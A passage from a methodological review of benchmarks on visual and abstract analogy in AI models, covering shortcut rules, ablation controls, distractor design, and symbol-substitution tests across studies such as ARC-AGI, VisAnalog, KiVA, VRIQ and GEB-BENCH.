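Few of the rules for stacked shapes mentioned a three-dimensional arrangement. Most used two-dimensional features such as density or the overlap between the rectangles around two shapes. For "clean up", models often relied on local patterns or separate cases. They recognized alternating lines fairly well but had trouble picking out individual objects.

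The same few tools appeared in the rules for many concepts: rectangles drawn around shapes, checks on the four or eight surrounding cells, and paths traced cell by cell to an edge. Beger and colleagues compare them to a general-purpose toolbox.

The clustering may occur because models fall back on unintended rules when a concept is unfamiliar or hard. The concepts at the top of the table support this explanation: "clean up" had the lowest accuracy from text and stacked shapes the second lowest. "Horizontal and vertical" supports it less well, because o3, Claude and Gemini averaged about 62% from text on those tasks, close to their average across all concepts, yet nearly half of the rules that fit were unintended. If several of these tasks have only a few plausible outputs, that could explain both results, because an unintended rule would often lead to the right grid.

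The percentages are less precise than they look. The text figure for "clean up" corresponds to 23 of 44 rules, or a multiple of that, and the image figure for "same and different" to 11 of 23. Each concept has only ten tasks, and the three test items in a task share demonstrations, so one misleading set can affect several rules. The high share for stacked shapes is probably real, since it appears with both text and image inputs, but the order of the concepts below it is uncertain.

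The same counts cast doubt on the previous section's figure of 412 items for which o3 found the intended rule from text. In the main text runs, 412 of o3's rules, 346 of Claude's and 326 of Gemini's fit the demonstrations, whether intended or not. The study reports the same three numbers for the items on which each model stated the intended rule in at least one run, and its image figures match in the same way. The 412 therefore probably includes items on which o3 stated only an unintended rule. o3 found the intended rule from text on at least 275 items, but the exact total is unknown.

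### The words in the rules

The word count mentioned in the previous section compared 2,456 human rules with 914 rules from o3, Claude and Gemini. People's rules more often named objects, while the models' rules more often named cells, rows and values. The script reduced each word to its base form, so that "filling" and "fills" both counted as "fill", and then checked whether each rule contained at least one word from a list.

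The difference in object words appeared in intended, unintended and incorrect rules. Models used object words noticeably less often in their unintended rules than in their other rules, while people showed no such drop. This suggests that people and models go wrong in different ways, although the comparison includes only 122 unintended human rules. Some of the drop may also come from the grading, because a grader has more reason to call a rule unintended if it never mentions an object.

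The team also made a separate word list for each of the 16 concepts. People used words from these lists more often than the models did for 13 of the concepts, though sometimes only slightly more often.

The main weakness is that the researchers picked the word lists by hand and could have unintentionally favoured words that separated the two groups. They call the concept results preliminary for this reason. The lists are also too broad. The one for "extract objects" includes "crop" and "rectangle", so it counts o3's rule about cropping a rectangle around the colour missing from the first row and column, even though the graders had marked that rule unintended. The list for stacked shapes includes "top", which could also refer to the top row of the grid. Longer rules are also more likely to contain a listed word. The analysis shows that people and models describe their solutions differently,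 but using a listed word is poor evidence that the solver understood the concept.

### Misread images

When a model works from images, a rule that looks like a shortcut may come from misreading them. For example, in a puzzle where the tallest bar turns grey, both demonstrations might show a five-cell bar on the left and four-cell bars elsewhere. A model that misses the top row of each grid would read all the bars as equal in height, so it would state that the leftmost bar turns grey. That rule also fits the real demonstrations, so a grader would mark it correct-unintended, even though it is a sensible conclusion from the grids as the model read them.

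If the rule fits only the misread version of the puzzle, graders will mark it incorrect. Misreading can therefore add to both categories and make a model look worse at abstraction than it is.

Visual errors appeared in about half of o3's gradable image answers, 59.7% of Claude's and 77.3% of Gemini's. Some came from matching colours to the wrong numbers. Graders mostly had to infer visual errors from the rule and the output grid, because the prompt did not ask models to copy the demonstrations. In the bar puzzle, a model could misread the heights and still give a rule and an output that agreed, leaving no sign of the error.

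### Possible causes

Beger and colleagues suggest that the text encoding gives models cues that people never see. How much these cues add to the total number of shortcuts is hard to determine. The published results for o3 allow a rough comparison, again counting only rules that fit the demonstrations:

| o3 setting | Unintended share, text | Unintended share, images |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 28% | 13% |
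| Medium effort | 34% | 16% |
| Low effort, Python | 37% | 21% |
| Medium effort, Python | 33% | 32% |

Without Python, the unintended share was about twice as high from text as from images, as one would expect if the digits provide extra shortcuts. With Python at medium effort, when o3 could turn the images into numbers, the difference almost disappeared. However, at medium effort without Python, o3 found a fitting rule for 398 text items but only 174 image items, which may have been the easier ones.

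The team tested more directly whether the encoding matters by replacing the digits with symbols, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell. This does not show that the model had been using number shortcuts, because the team graded only the output grids. The encoding is still the best-supported of the proposed causes.

Another suggestion is that models have only a weak prior for objects, meaning they don't readily assume a grid is made up of objects. The word counts, the neighbour rules, and the trouble with "clean up" and stacked shapes all fit this idea. But none of these results tests it separately from the effect of the input, since rows of digits may lead any solver to think in cells. Both concepts also had high unintended shares with images, which suggests that digits are not the whole explanation, but Python and misreading could have contributed to those results.

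The team also proposes that models look for complicated descriptions once simple ones have failed. This is conjecture, because the graders saw only the final rules and could not tell whether o3 had tried anything simpler before its repeating-row algorithm. Misreading the puzzle could also produce such a rule, since one wrongly placed cell is enough to make the simple relation fail.

If longer searches lead to stranger rules, more reasoning effort should produce more of them, but the results support this only weakly. With text input, o3's unintended rules became more common at medium effort when it had no Python, but their share barely changed when it had Python.

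## Removing or supplying parts of the puzzle

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without relying on stated rules, by changing the model's input and scoring only its answers. If a model still succeeds after they remove the part of the puzzle that shows the relation, it used something else. If it succeeds only after they give it the relation, it had failed to infer the relation from the pictures.

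In an A:B::C:? puzzle, only the change from A to B shows the relation. A model that sees C and four options, but not A or B, should therefore get about 25% of the answers right by guessing. A clearly higher score means that C, the question or the options contain a clue. The model might not use that clue when it has the whole puzzle, so the test shows that a shortcut is available but doesn't measure how often the model uses it.

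A model that scores at the guessing rate without the demonstrations may still use shortcuts when it has them. The rules about colour numbers and neighbouring cells in the previous section came from the demonstrations, so removing the demonstrations would also remove those shortcuts, along with the intended relation. Finding such shortcuts requires other methods, such as redrawing the puzzle with different objects.

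### Options that give away the answer

Suppose the missing panel of a matrix puzzle should show a large red square, and the designer makes each distractor by changing one attribute:

| Option | Size | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | red | square |
| B | large | red | circle |
| C (answer) | large | red | square |
| D | large | blue | square |

Three of the four options are large, three are red and three are squares. A solver that picks the most common size, colour and shape chooses the correct answer, option C, without looking at the matrix. Shuffling the options does not remove this shortcut, because the answer still shares two attributes with every distractor, while any two distractors share only one.

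The designer can prevent this by choosing different distractors:

| Option | Size | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | blue | square |
| B | large | blue | circle |
| C (answer) | large | red | square |
| D | small | red | circle |

Now every size, colour and shape appears twice among the options, and any two options share exactly one attribute. The options alone give no clue to the answer, so a solver without the matrix gets 25% right.

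The balanced set also has a weakness. Only option C is both large and red, so a solver that works out the rules for size and colour doesn't need the rule for shape. Offering all eight combinations of size, colour and shape would make all three rules necessary and cut the chance of guessing correctly to 12.5%.

### Questions answered without the image

Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, looked for clues of this kind in questions about diagrams rather than analogies. They tested 15 open-source vision-language models on four-option questions about 1,500 Wikipedia diagrams. They then replaced the diagram with a blank image for the simplest questions, which ask the model to identify something, such as the colour that represents a group of countries on a map. The models answered 80.6% of these correctly on average with the diagram. Without it, they generally still scored above chance,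 and some did about as well as before. Chi and colleagues estimate the effect at about 15% and attribute it to superficial patterns in the wording of the questions and options.

These clues remained even though, before the tests, the team had dropped any diagram whose identification question Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in two runs without the picture. Other models evidently found clues that Gemini had missed.

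Chi and colleagues also estimate that recalled knowledge had an effect of about 5%, but on weaker evidence. The models did worse at identifying things in a diagram than on questions about relations, background knowledge and reasoning, where they averaged 86.4%. The researchers infer that the models answered some of these other questions from memory. But the models also scored about 2 points lower on identification when they received the diagram's content as sentences, so some of the gap probably reflects the difficulty of the questions. Chi and colleagues base a third estimate, about 2% for remembered images, on slightly better accuracy with the original diagrams than with simplified graphs of the same content.

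A correct answer without the image can also be luck. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions about real images, with the images removed. At least one model was right on 2,190 of them (46%). This count is poor evidence of a shortcut, because guessing could produce a similar one. If five models guess, the chance that at least one is right is 76% on a four-option question and 97% on a yes/no question. The set has 536 yes/no questions and 2,280 multiple-choice questions with between two and ten options. If every multiple-choice question had four options, guessing alone would produce about 2,260 such cases, or about 2,060 without GPT-5.5, which usually returned nothing.

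Testing more models makes it easier to rule out lucky guesses. *DatBench* (2026) tested 27 models on questions without the images. If all of them guess on a four-option question, about seven will be right, so a question that nearly all 27 answer correctly must be answerable from its text. AI2D, a collection of science diagrams, contains a noticeable group of such questions, and *DatBench* removed the ones that models could solve without the images. The same text-only check works on training data.

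Repeating each question also helps show whether a model is guessing. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model that could not see the images made three attempts at each of 522 visual tasks. It passed 67 tasks at least once, but only 4 on all three attempts. If it had been flipping coins on two-way questions, about 10 of those 67 would have been passed all three times. The model passed fewer, so it was probably guessing.

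Consistent success can also be misleading, because a model that always answers "two" will be right every time the answer is two. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) attributes many of the scores that models keep when images are removed to fixed answers that match frequent labels. In such cases, the appropriate baseline is the score of the best fixed answer, which can be well above the random-guessing rate.

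### The wrong-image control in VisAnalog

*VisAnalog* (Li, Chickering and colleagues, 2026) applied controls of this sort to analogies. A computer makes the same edit to two photographs, A and C, to produce B and D. The model sees A, B and C and answers a written, four-option question about D, which it is not shown. In one question, the options describe the colour, orientation and position of the lettering on an aircraft.

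The five kinds of edit are zooming in on the centre, swapping two quarters of the picture, rotating it, flipping it and shifting its hues. Each puzzle uses one to four of them in a fixed order. The prompt lists all five, so the model only has to work out which ones apply and in what form. There are up to 15 possibilities for one edit, 83 for two, 213 for three and 252 for four. Annotators removed puzzles in which A and B did not determine the edits, for example because the photograph was nearly symmetrical.

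The table gives accuracy by number of edits. The published percentages are consistent with 226, 159, 157 and 75 questions for one, two, three and four edits, and the last column uses those counts.

| Solver | 1 edit | 2 edits | 3 edits | 4 edits | All 617 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.4% | 66.0% | 49.0% | 30.7% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.3% | 59.7% | 51.6% | 24.0% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 49.7% | 48.4% | 29.3% | 54.8% |
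| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.8% | 39.6% | 43.3% | 52.0% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.4% | 34.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 51.3% | 32.1% | 21.7% | 26.7% | 35.8% |
| People (40 questions) | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% | – |

On 75 questions, a solver that guesses will usually score between 15% and 35%. Five of the six models, including o3, fall in that range at four edits. They may still have worked out part of the relation. The distractors describe the results of plausible mistakes, such as leaving out one edit, so a model that finds three of the four edits can choose the distractor that matches its mistake.

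In the wrong-image control, the models saw the unedited picture C in place of D and answered the same question. If general expectations or the wording of the options were enough to find the answer, accuracy would have stayed above the guessing rate of 25%, but it was near or below that rate. The models were answering from the picture they were shown. Scores below 25% make sense because C often matches a distractor that leaves out an edit.

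Because this control still shows C, it does not fully test what models can do with the options alone. A model may choose the option that matches C and ignore a clue in the options that it would otherwise use. The distractors could contain such a clue. With three or more edits, each distractor can leave out a different edit, and the answer then has the most in common with the other options, like the large red square. Li and colleagues asked for options of similar length and style, but they report no test in which models saw only the options.

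Most of the models did little better than guessing on the longest sequences of edits, where a shortcut based on comparing options should work best. This is some evidence that they did not rely on one. The exception is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose score rose from 43.3% at three edits to 52.0% at four. It may have used a clue in the options, but the team's filtering of questions may also explain the rise. To remove faulty questions, the team showed picture D to Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-90B-Vision and kept only the questions that at least one of them answered correctly. This filter favours Qwen2.5-VL-72B when D is visible. If that model tends to choose certain wordings regardless of the picture, the filter may also raise its score when D is hidden.

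Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the benchmark's questions and distractors. There is no obvious sign that this helped it, since it scored slightly below Gemini 2.5 Flash overall.

The human baseline is small, and Li and colleagues describe it as a sanity check. Two annotators, who also knew the list of possible edits, solved ten questions for each number of edits and then settled their disagreements. A score of nine out of ten is consistent with a true accuracy as low as about 56%. That is still well above o3's 30.7% on four edits, but two people who settle their disagreements probably do better than one person working alone.

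### Showing the target or supplying the transformation

The same study also gave the models the target picture D itself, so they only had to read the answer off it. Accuracy was often above 80%, so most of the failures on the full puzzle did not come from unclear questions or an inability to see the relevant detail. In another condition, two of the models received picture C and an exact description T of the edits. They no longer had to infer the relation, but they still had to work out what C would look like after the edits.

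Let Acc(A, B, C) be accuracy on the full puzzle, Acc(C, T) accuracy with the edits supplied, and Acc(D) accuracy with the target visible. Li and colleagues define two gaps:

inference gap = Acc(C, T) − Acc(A, B, C)

application gap = Acc(D) − Acc(C, T)

Together they add up to the whole difference between seeing D and having to deduce it. Below, accuracy is in percent and gaps are in percentage points. The figures in the D column follow from the published gaps.

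| Model and number of edits | Full puzzle | Edits supplied | Target D shown | Inference gap | Application gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B, 1 | 51.3 | 70.8 | 80.5 | 19.5 | 9.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, 2 | 32.1 | 70.4 | 79.2 | 38.4 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, 3 | 21.7 | 62.4 | 77.7 | 40.8 | 15.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B, 4 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 80.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, 1 | 58.4 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 13.7 | 1.8 |
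| Qwen3-VL-8B, 2 | 34.0 | 67.9 | 68.5 | 34.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, 3 | 29.3 | 61.8 | 68.2 | 32.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, 4 | 30.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 | 21.3 | 17.3 |

With two edits, InternVL3.5-38B got 32.1% right on the full puzzle and 70.4% when given the edits. Showing it the target added only another 9 points. For both models, inference accounts for at least two-thirds of the total gap with up to three edits and about half with four. The inference gap is smaller at four edits because accuracy on the full puzzle had already reached the guessing rate and could hardly fall further, while accuracy with the edits supplied kept dropping. The smaller gap therefore does not mean the models became better at inferring.

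These results are evidence against shortcuts on this benchmark. A model with a good shortcut would do well on the full puzzle and gain little from being given the edits, but these two models gained a lot. Their errors came mostly from failing to infer the relation. The evidence is weaker for puzzles with a single edit, where all six models scored far above 25% on the full puzzle. The study also reports the gaps only for two open models, so we cannot tell from it where o3's errors came from.

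Supplying the edits also reduces the input from three images to one and puts the relation in words, which the model may handle better than pictures. Part of the inference gap could therefore come from the difficulty of keeping three images apart. A control that supplies the edits in words but keeps all three images would help settle this.

### Combining two relations

Du and colleagues also supplied the relation, in puzzles where the solver must combine the changes from two pairs of pictures. An invented case shows what the three operations do. Let the changes in the two pairs be

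T₁ = {(colour, wood → red), (number, one → two)}

T₂ = {(colour, wood → red), (position, on → under)}

and let the new picture show one cup on a wooden chair. The union of T₁ and T₂ contains all three changes, so the answer is two cups under a red chair. The intersection contains only the change they share, which gives one cup on a red chair. The difference T₁ \ T₂ leaves the change in number, which gives two cups on a wooden chair.

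The prompt specifies which operation to use. The model answers with a caption, so it has no options to compare. The benchmark has nine everyday items, two kinds of furniture, four positions, two numbers and three colours, or 432 possible descriptions, so a blind guess is almost never right. GPT-4o graded the captions, and its grades matched human labels on 98% of a sample of 200.

GPT-5.1 solved 81.2% of the puzzles with only one pair, and between 51.0% and 75.0% of those where it had to combine two. Three human participants made no mistakes on the combined puzzles.

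In half of the main combined puzzles, both pairs start from the picture that the model must later transform, so the model can copy the changed features directly and has much less need to transfer a relation. In the other half, all the starting pictures differ. The table gives accuracy with the same starting picture first, then with different ones.

| Model | Union | Intersection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
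| GPT-5.1 | 64.6% → 51.0% | 75.0% → 73.0% | 59.0% → 62.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.6% → 40.4% | 62.8% → 67.2% | 59.4% → 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.4% → 37.4% | 60.2% → 64.2% | 41.4% → 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% → 9.0% | 34.0% → 36.0% | 25.6% → 21.2% |

Du and colleagues conclude that models generally do worse when the starting pictures differ, perhaps because shallow visual features help them when the pictures match. The union results support this conclusion, with drops of 11 to 18 points, but three of these four models did slightly better with different pictures on the intersection puzzles. Each figure is based on 500 puzzles, so changes of a few points could be due to chance. A change that both pairs share also appears twice, which may make it easier to spot in unfamiliar pictures.

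To test whether inference was the obstacle, the team gave the models the correct list of changes for each pair in 100 union puzzles. They compared this with two versions in which the models had to find the changes themselves, either in a fixed format or in their own words.

| Model | Fixed format | Own words | Changes supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 51% | 86% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60% | 78% | 94% |
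| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 90% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 86% | 97% |

All four models did well once they were given the changes. Du and colleagues take this to mean that models can combine and apply relations but struggle to infer them, and they say the format matters only slightly. Yet more than half of the improvement for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came from letting them use their own words. The difference between the last two columns is a better estimate of how much the models struggle to infer relations. It is 35 points for GPT-4o but only 9 to 16 for the other three.

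### What changed, how, and what comes next

*KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2025) instead breaks each analogy into three questions. The solver sees an everyday object that changes in colour, size, number or orientation, or turns into its mirror image. The first question asks what kind of change took place, and the second asks for the exact change, such as "objects become bigger". The third shows three changes to a new object and asks which one matches. Solvers are asked the second question only if they answer the first correctly, but they are always asked the third.

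The study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compared four models with 250 adults and 42 children aged three to five, all working from images. Adults were nearly perfect on all three questions. The models usually did well on the first question, but their performance fell with each later one. Even the best model, OpenAI's o1, did worse than the children at carrying over changes in number and mirror images. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

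A model that picks the right picture after misidentifying the change might have taken a shortcut. In all five categories, o1 was significantly more accurate on the last question when it had answered the earlier ones correctly. GPT-4V showed this pattern only for colour and size. The open models LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS showed no link, but they were guessing on the last question.

These results give little sign of a shortcut. With three options, a model that has misunderstood the change will pick the right picture about a third of the time. A higher rate would not prove a shortcut either, because a solver may recognize a change without being able to name it. Yiu and colleagues found that a vision model trained without language could solve some of the colour and size puzzles. The link in o1's answers also does not prove that naming the change helped it, because some changes may be easier to see,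 which would improve all three answers.

In a more direct test, the team supplied the correct change for a tenth of the puzzles on number, rotation and mirror images, the models' three weakest categories. The models still mostly failed to pick the right picture. Without the first two questions, o1's accuracy stayed the same for number, fell for rotation and rose for mirror images. Children did worse without the questions, and adults were just as accurate but slower.

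In another control, the two pictures were identical, and LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS claimed in every case that something had changed. This habit is a small shortcut on the ordinary puzzles, where "no change" is always a wrong option for the first two questions. A model that never picks it has a one-in-three chance of guessing the first question correctly instead of one in four, and a one-in-two chance on the second instead of one in three. Scores slightly above the official guessing rate on those questions therefore don't show that a model saw the change.

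The easier version of the test also allows a shortcut on the last question, because the new object starts with the same number, size and orientation as the old one. If two cups become three, and the new picture starts with two hats, a solver can look for three hats without noticing that the rule is "add one". In the version for adults, the starting values differ. If the new picture starts with four hats, the right answer is five, and a solver that looks for three would choose a picture in which one hat disappears. On that version, o1 came close to adults only for colour. Colour is also the only category in which the intended rule is to copy the end result (for example, everything turns red).

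The models in *KiVA* had trouble applying a change even when identifying it was not the problem, whereas the other two studies found that inferring the change was the main obstacle. The form of the answer may explain the difference. Du and colleagues supplied the changes in words and asked for a caption, so a model that has interpreted the last picture correctly can finish by editing a sentence. Li and colleagues also used verbal answers, but the model has to work out where parts of a photograph end up, and the application gap grew with the number of edits. In *KiVA*, Yiu and colleagues had models compare pictures of rotated and mirrored objects, which is hard to do in words. None of the three studies tested both verbal and pictorial answers on the same puzzles, so this explanation is a guess.

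## Changing the appearance while keeping the relation

A solver that has found the intended relation should still answer correctly when the puzzle looks different. Researchers can therefore change something that shouldn't matter, such as the characters that stand for colours, and compare accuracy before and after. Unlike the tests in the previous section, this removes nothing from the puzzle.

If accuracy falls when a puzzle's appearance changes but its relation stays the same, the model depended on something in the old appearance. It may have lost a shortcut, or the new version may be harder for it to process. Steady accuracy doesn't prove that the model used the intended relation, because a shortcut can survive the change.

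### From digits to symbols

In this invented puzzle, the smaller object disappears. The right-hand version replaces each digit with a symbol.

```
Digits                       Symbols
2 2 0 0      2 2 0 0         & & ! !      & & ! !
2 2 0 3  ->  2 2 0 0         & & ! @  ->  & & ! !
0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0         ! ! ! !      ! ! ! !
```

When the puzzle uses digits, the rules "remove the odd number" and "remove the higher number" also fit the examples. Replacing the digits with symbols keeps every size, shape and position the same, but @ is neither odd nor higher than &. If s is the replacement and r\* is the intended relation, the correct answer to the new test grid s(x) is s(r\*(x)), which is the original answer with the same symbols substituted. The replacement therefore doesn't affect a solver that ignores the numbers.

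The rule "remove the rarest colour" also fits and works equally well with symbols, but it is still a shortcut. In a grid with a four-cell red object and two green objects of three and two cells, red is the rarest colour, but the smallest object is green. The symbol test therefore only targets shortcuts that use numbers.

Beger and colleagues ran this test after seeing many rules based on colour numbers. For example, when the task was to remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, used the colour number to break ties, and removed the first two. With symbols, it would have needed another way to break ties.

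The team replaced the digits 0 to 9 with ! ? & @ # % $ ^ ~ and / in the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. It gave GPT-5.2 the original and altered versions as text, with the same prompt and medium reasoning effort, and ran the model on each set twice.

| Task set and pass | Digits | Symbols | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first | 77.2% | 63.2% | 14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1, second | 80.8% | 67.1% | 13.7 |
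| ARC-AGI-2, first | 22.5% | 16.8% | 5.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, second | 23.5% | 13.5% | 10.0 |

The ARC-AGI-1 result is clearly more than chance variation. Two passes with the same encoding differed by less than 4 points, while the weaker digit pass scored 10 points higher than the stronger symbol pass. The drop on ARC-AGI-2 is less certain because that set is much smaller, although the drop appeared in both passes. Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it covers only one model at one effort level.

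### Why the scores fell

GPT-5.2 may have used number shortcuts on some tasks and failed without them. The drop in its score would not measure how often it used them, because a model that loses a shortcut may find the intended relation instead and score the same.

Beger and colleagues put more weight on training. They think that models have been trained on ARC tasks written in digits and have overfitted to that encoding, and that number shortcuts may be part of the problem. GPT-5.2 may also have memorized some of the answers and failed to recognize the same tasks when they were written in symbols.

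This argument depends on models reading symbols as easily as digits, which they may not do. A run of punctuation marks may split into tokens less regularly than a row of digits, and some of the symbols have special meanings in code. A model that loses track of the columns will get the grid wrong even if it has the right rule.

Further tests could separate these explanations, because each predicts a different pattern:

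| Test | If number shortcuts are the cause | If familiarity is the cause | If symbols are hard to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the digits but shuffle which colour each stands for | Little change on average | Drop | No change |
| Compare symbol tasks whose digit versions did or didn't allow a number rule | Drop mainly where a number rule fitted | Drop in both groups | Drop in both groups |
| State the rule and ask the model only to apply it to symbols | Little or no drop | Perhaps a small drop | Drop |

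In the first test, a model that relies on number shortcuts should perform about the same after shuffling, because shuffling creates about as many numerical coincidences as it destroys. The most direct test would keep the digits and recolour only the test grid, so that a number rule and the intended relation give different answers. A model using the number rule would then make a specific mistake that unfamiliarity or poor reading would not readily explain. This test works only for tasks whose relation doesn't depend on particular colours.

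### Geometric shapes and everyday objects

Images allow much larger changes in appearance. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) compared 788 puzzles made of geometric shapes with 603 that show real objects and scenes. Both groups cover the same five kinds of task: completing a sequence, completing a matrix, finding the odd one out, rotating a figure, and picturing an object in three dimensions. Each puzzle has four options, and the models received the puzzles as images. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five kinds of task.

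| Solver | Abstract shapes | Natural objects |
|---|---|---|
| 17 older or smaller models, average | 26.8% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.3% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.0% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| People (150 puzzles of each type) | 90.3% | 97.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 scored 37 and 30 points higher with natural objects than with abstract shapes. People scored only 7 points higher, although they had little room to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower, but only because of the rotation puzzles, where it solved 84.8% of the abstract versions and 35.1% of the natural ones. On the other four kinds of puzzle, it averaged 67.4% with abstract shapes and 75.0% with natural objects.

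These differences are weaker evidence than the symbol test because the puzzles are matched by category, not one by one, so the natural puzzles may be easier. Models can also solve some natural puzzles with knowledge that wouldn't help with abstract shapes, such as a row of rotating triangles. One sequence shows a frog egg, a tadpole and a tadpole with legs, and the options are a frog egg, an adult frog, a fish and a lizard. A model that knows how frogs grow can pick the adult frog from the last picture, without comparing all three.

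The test conditions may have widened the gaps too. GPT-5.6 Sol could write up to 16,384 tokens per puzzle, while the shared script stopped other commercial models at 1,024. If abstract puzzles need longer reasoning, the lower limit would reduce scores on them more than on other puzzles.

To check for perceptual trouble, the team had five models describe each of 209 puzzles before answering. GPT-5.2 then judged whether the descriptions were correct, and it agreed with human judges 92.8% of the time. The published counts show how often each model answered correctly after a good or a bad description:

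| Model | After a correct description | After an incorrect description |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 13 of 25 (52%) | 43 of 184 (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90 of 130 (69%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 of 193 (91%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 163 of 179 (91%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 156 of 177 (88%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |

The three older models did no better than guessing after an incorrect description, as one would expect if they had misread the puzzle. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were right as often after an incorrect description as after a correct one. They may have used a shortcut that didn't need the missing details. But Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues note that such models can work on a puzzle before they write the description, so these two may have picked up details that they left out of it. Some of the 62 descriptions judged incorrect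 were probably fine, since the judge made mistakes.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 28 points higher on sequences, 10 points higher on matrices and 4 points higher on odd-one-out puzzles when it was given a correct description of the image that didn't reveal the rule. Reading the image was therefore part of the model's difficulty, though text may also have been easier for it to work with than the picture.

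### One structure in pictures, stories and mathematics

*GEB-BENCH* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) changes the medium as well as the objects. Its 25 abstract structures, called motifs, include recursion, mirror symmetry and a bottleneck. Each motif appears in realistic or illustrated scenes, bare diagrams, short stories and a mathematical statement. The models received scenes and diagrams as images, and stories and statements as text.

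A story expresses its motif through the way it is told. For example, in a three-line story whose motif is mirror symmetry, Alice finds a red mitten and takes it to Bob in the first line, Marta pours tea in the second, and the third repeats the first word for word. A scene matches this story if its two halves mirror each other, whether or not it contains a mitten.

In the main matching task, the model sees a scene and picks which of four stories has the same motif. In separate questions, it chooses the motif of the scene and of each story from a list of four motifs. A model that labels all five items correctly has the information it needs to match the scene to the right story. The table shows how often the models did so.

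| Model | All 210 matching questions | Questions with all five labels correct | Match worked out from the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0% | 76.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 43.2% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.1% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.7% | 41.6% | 66.2% |

GPT-5.2 labelled all five items correctly on 62.9% of the questions, yet chose the right story on only 43.2% of those. When a simple program used GPT-5.2's labels to pick the story whose label matched the scene's, accuracy over all questions rose from 41.0% to 70.0%. The model could recognize the structures but often didn't use them to compare the items.

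It may have relied instead on subject matter or some other surface resemblance, but this is unknown. However, the labelling questions, unlike the matching question, also included descriptions of each motif, which indicated what to look for. Giving GPT-5.2 the correct label and description for the scene raised its accuracy to 80.5%, even though it still had to interpret the stories itself.

Ambiguous pictures could also produce wrong matches. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed the 210 scenes without seeing the intended labels, it gave just 39% of them the intended motif alone and accepted several motifs for another 45%. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions where Astra gave the scene and all four stories only their intended labels. Only about 31 questions qualified, but GPT-5.2 matched 38.7% of them directly and 90.3% through its labels, so ambiguity doesn't explain its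 failures. GPT-5.5 had a smaller gap, with 83.9% and 96.8%.

In another experiment, the models had to name each motif at seven levels of realism, from a bare diagram to a cluttered photorealistic scene.

| Model | Bare diagram | Simple vector illustration | Cluttered realistic scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0% | 84.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 73.3% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 93.3% | 76.0% |
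| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.0% | 69.3% | 49.3% |

All of the models did worse on the cluttered scenes than on the diagrams. GPT-5.5's drop of 5 points means little, because with only 25 diagrams, each one counts for 4 points. The other models' scores fell by 24 to 31 points. Realism hurt the models here, whereas in *VRIQ* most models did better with natural objects, probably because a frog or a tool can provide a clue to the answer, while clutter hides the structure. Zhang and colleagues varied the style, the objects and the visibility of the motif together, so the drop could be entirely because the motif was harder to see.

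### New rules in familiar pictures

A training experiment by Binze Li (2025), in *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, reverses the test. The puzzles keep their familiar look, but the relation is new. Li used I-RAVEN, a version of the RAVEN matrix puzzles with eight options and balanced distractors. Each property of the shapes, such as size or colour, follows one of four rules. With numbers standing for sizes, they look like this:

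| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Constant | 4, 4, 4 |
| Progression | 2, 3, 4 |
| Arithmetic | 2, 3, 5 (the first two add up to the third) |
| Distribute three | 2, 4, 7 in one row, then 4, 7, 2, then 7, 2, 4 |

Li removed every puzzle with a progression from the training data, trained three models on the rest, and tested them on the missing rule. A second version of the experiment left out both progression and arithmetic. The models are small networks trained only for these puzzles, not large multimodal models. The transformer received text listing each shape's properties as numbers, while CoPINet and DCNet received images. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

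| Model | One rule omitted: familiar rules | One rule omitted: new rule | Two rules omitted: familiar rules | Two rules omitted: new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 92.6% | 47.0% | 93.4% | 31.5% |
| CoPINet | 58.5% | 30.3% | 72.8% | 16.1% |
| DCNet | 56.9% | 36.4% | 77.4% | 23.9% |

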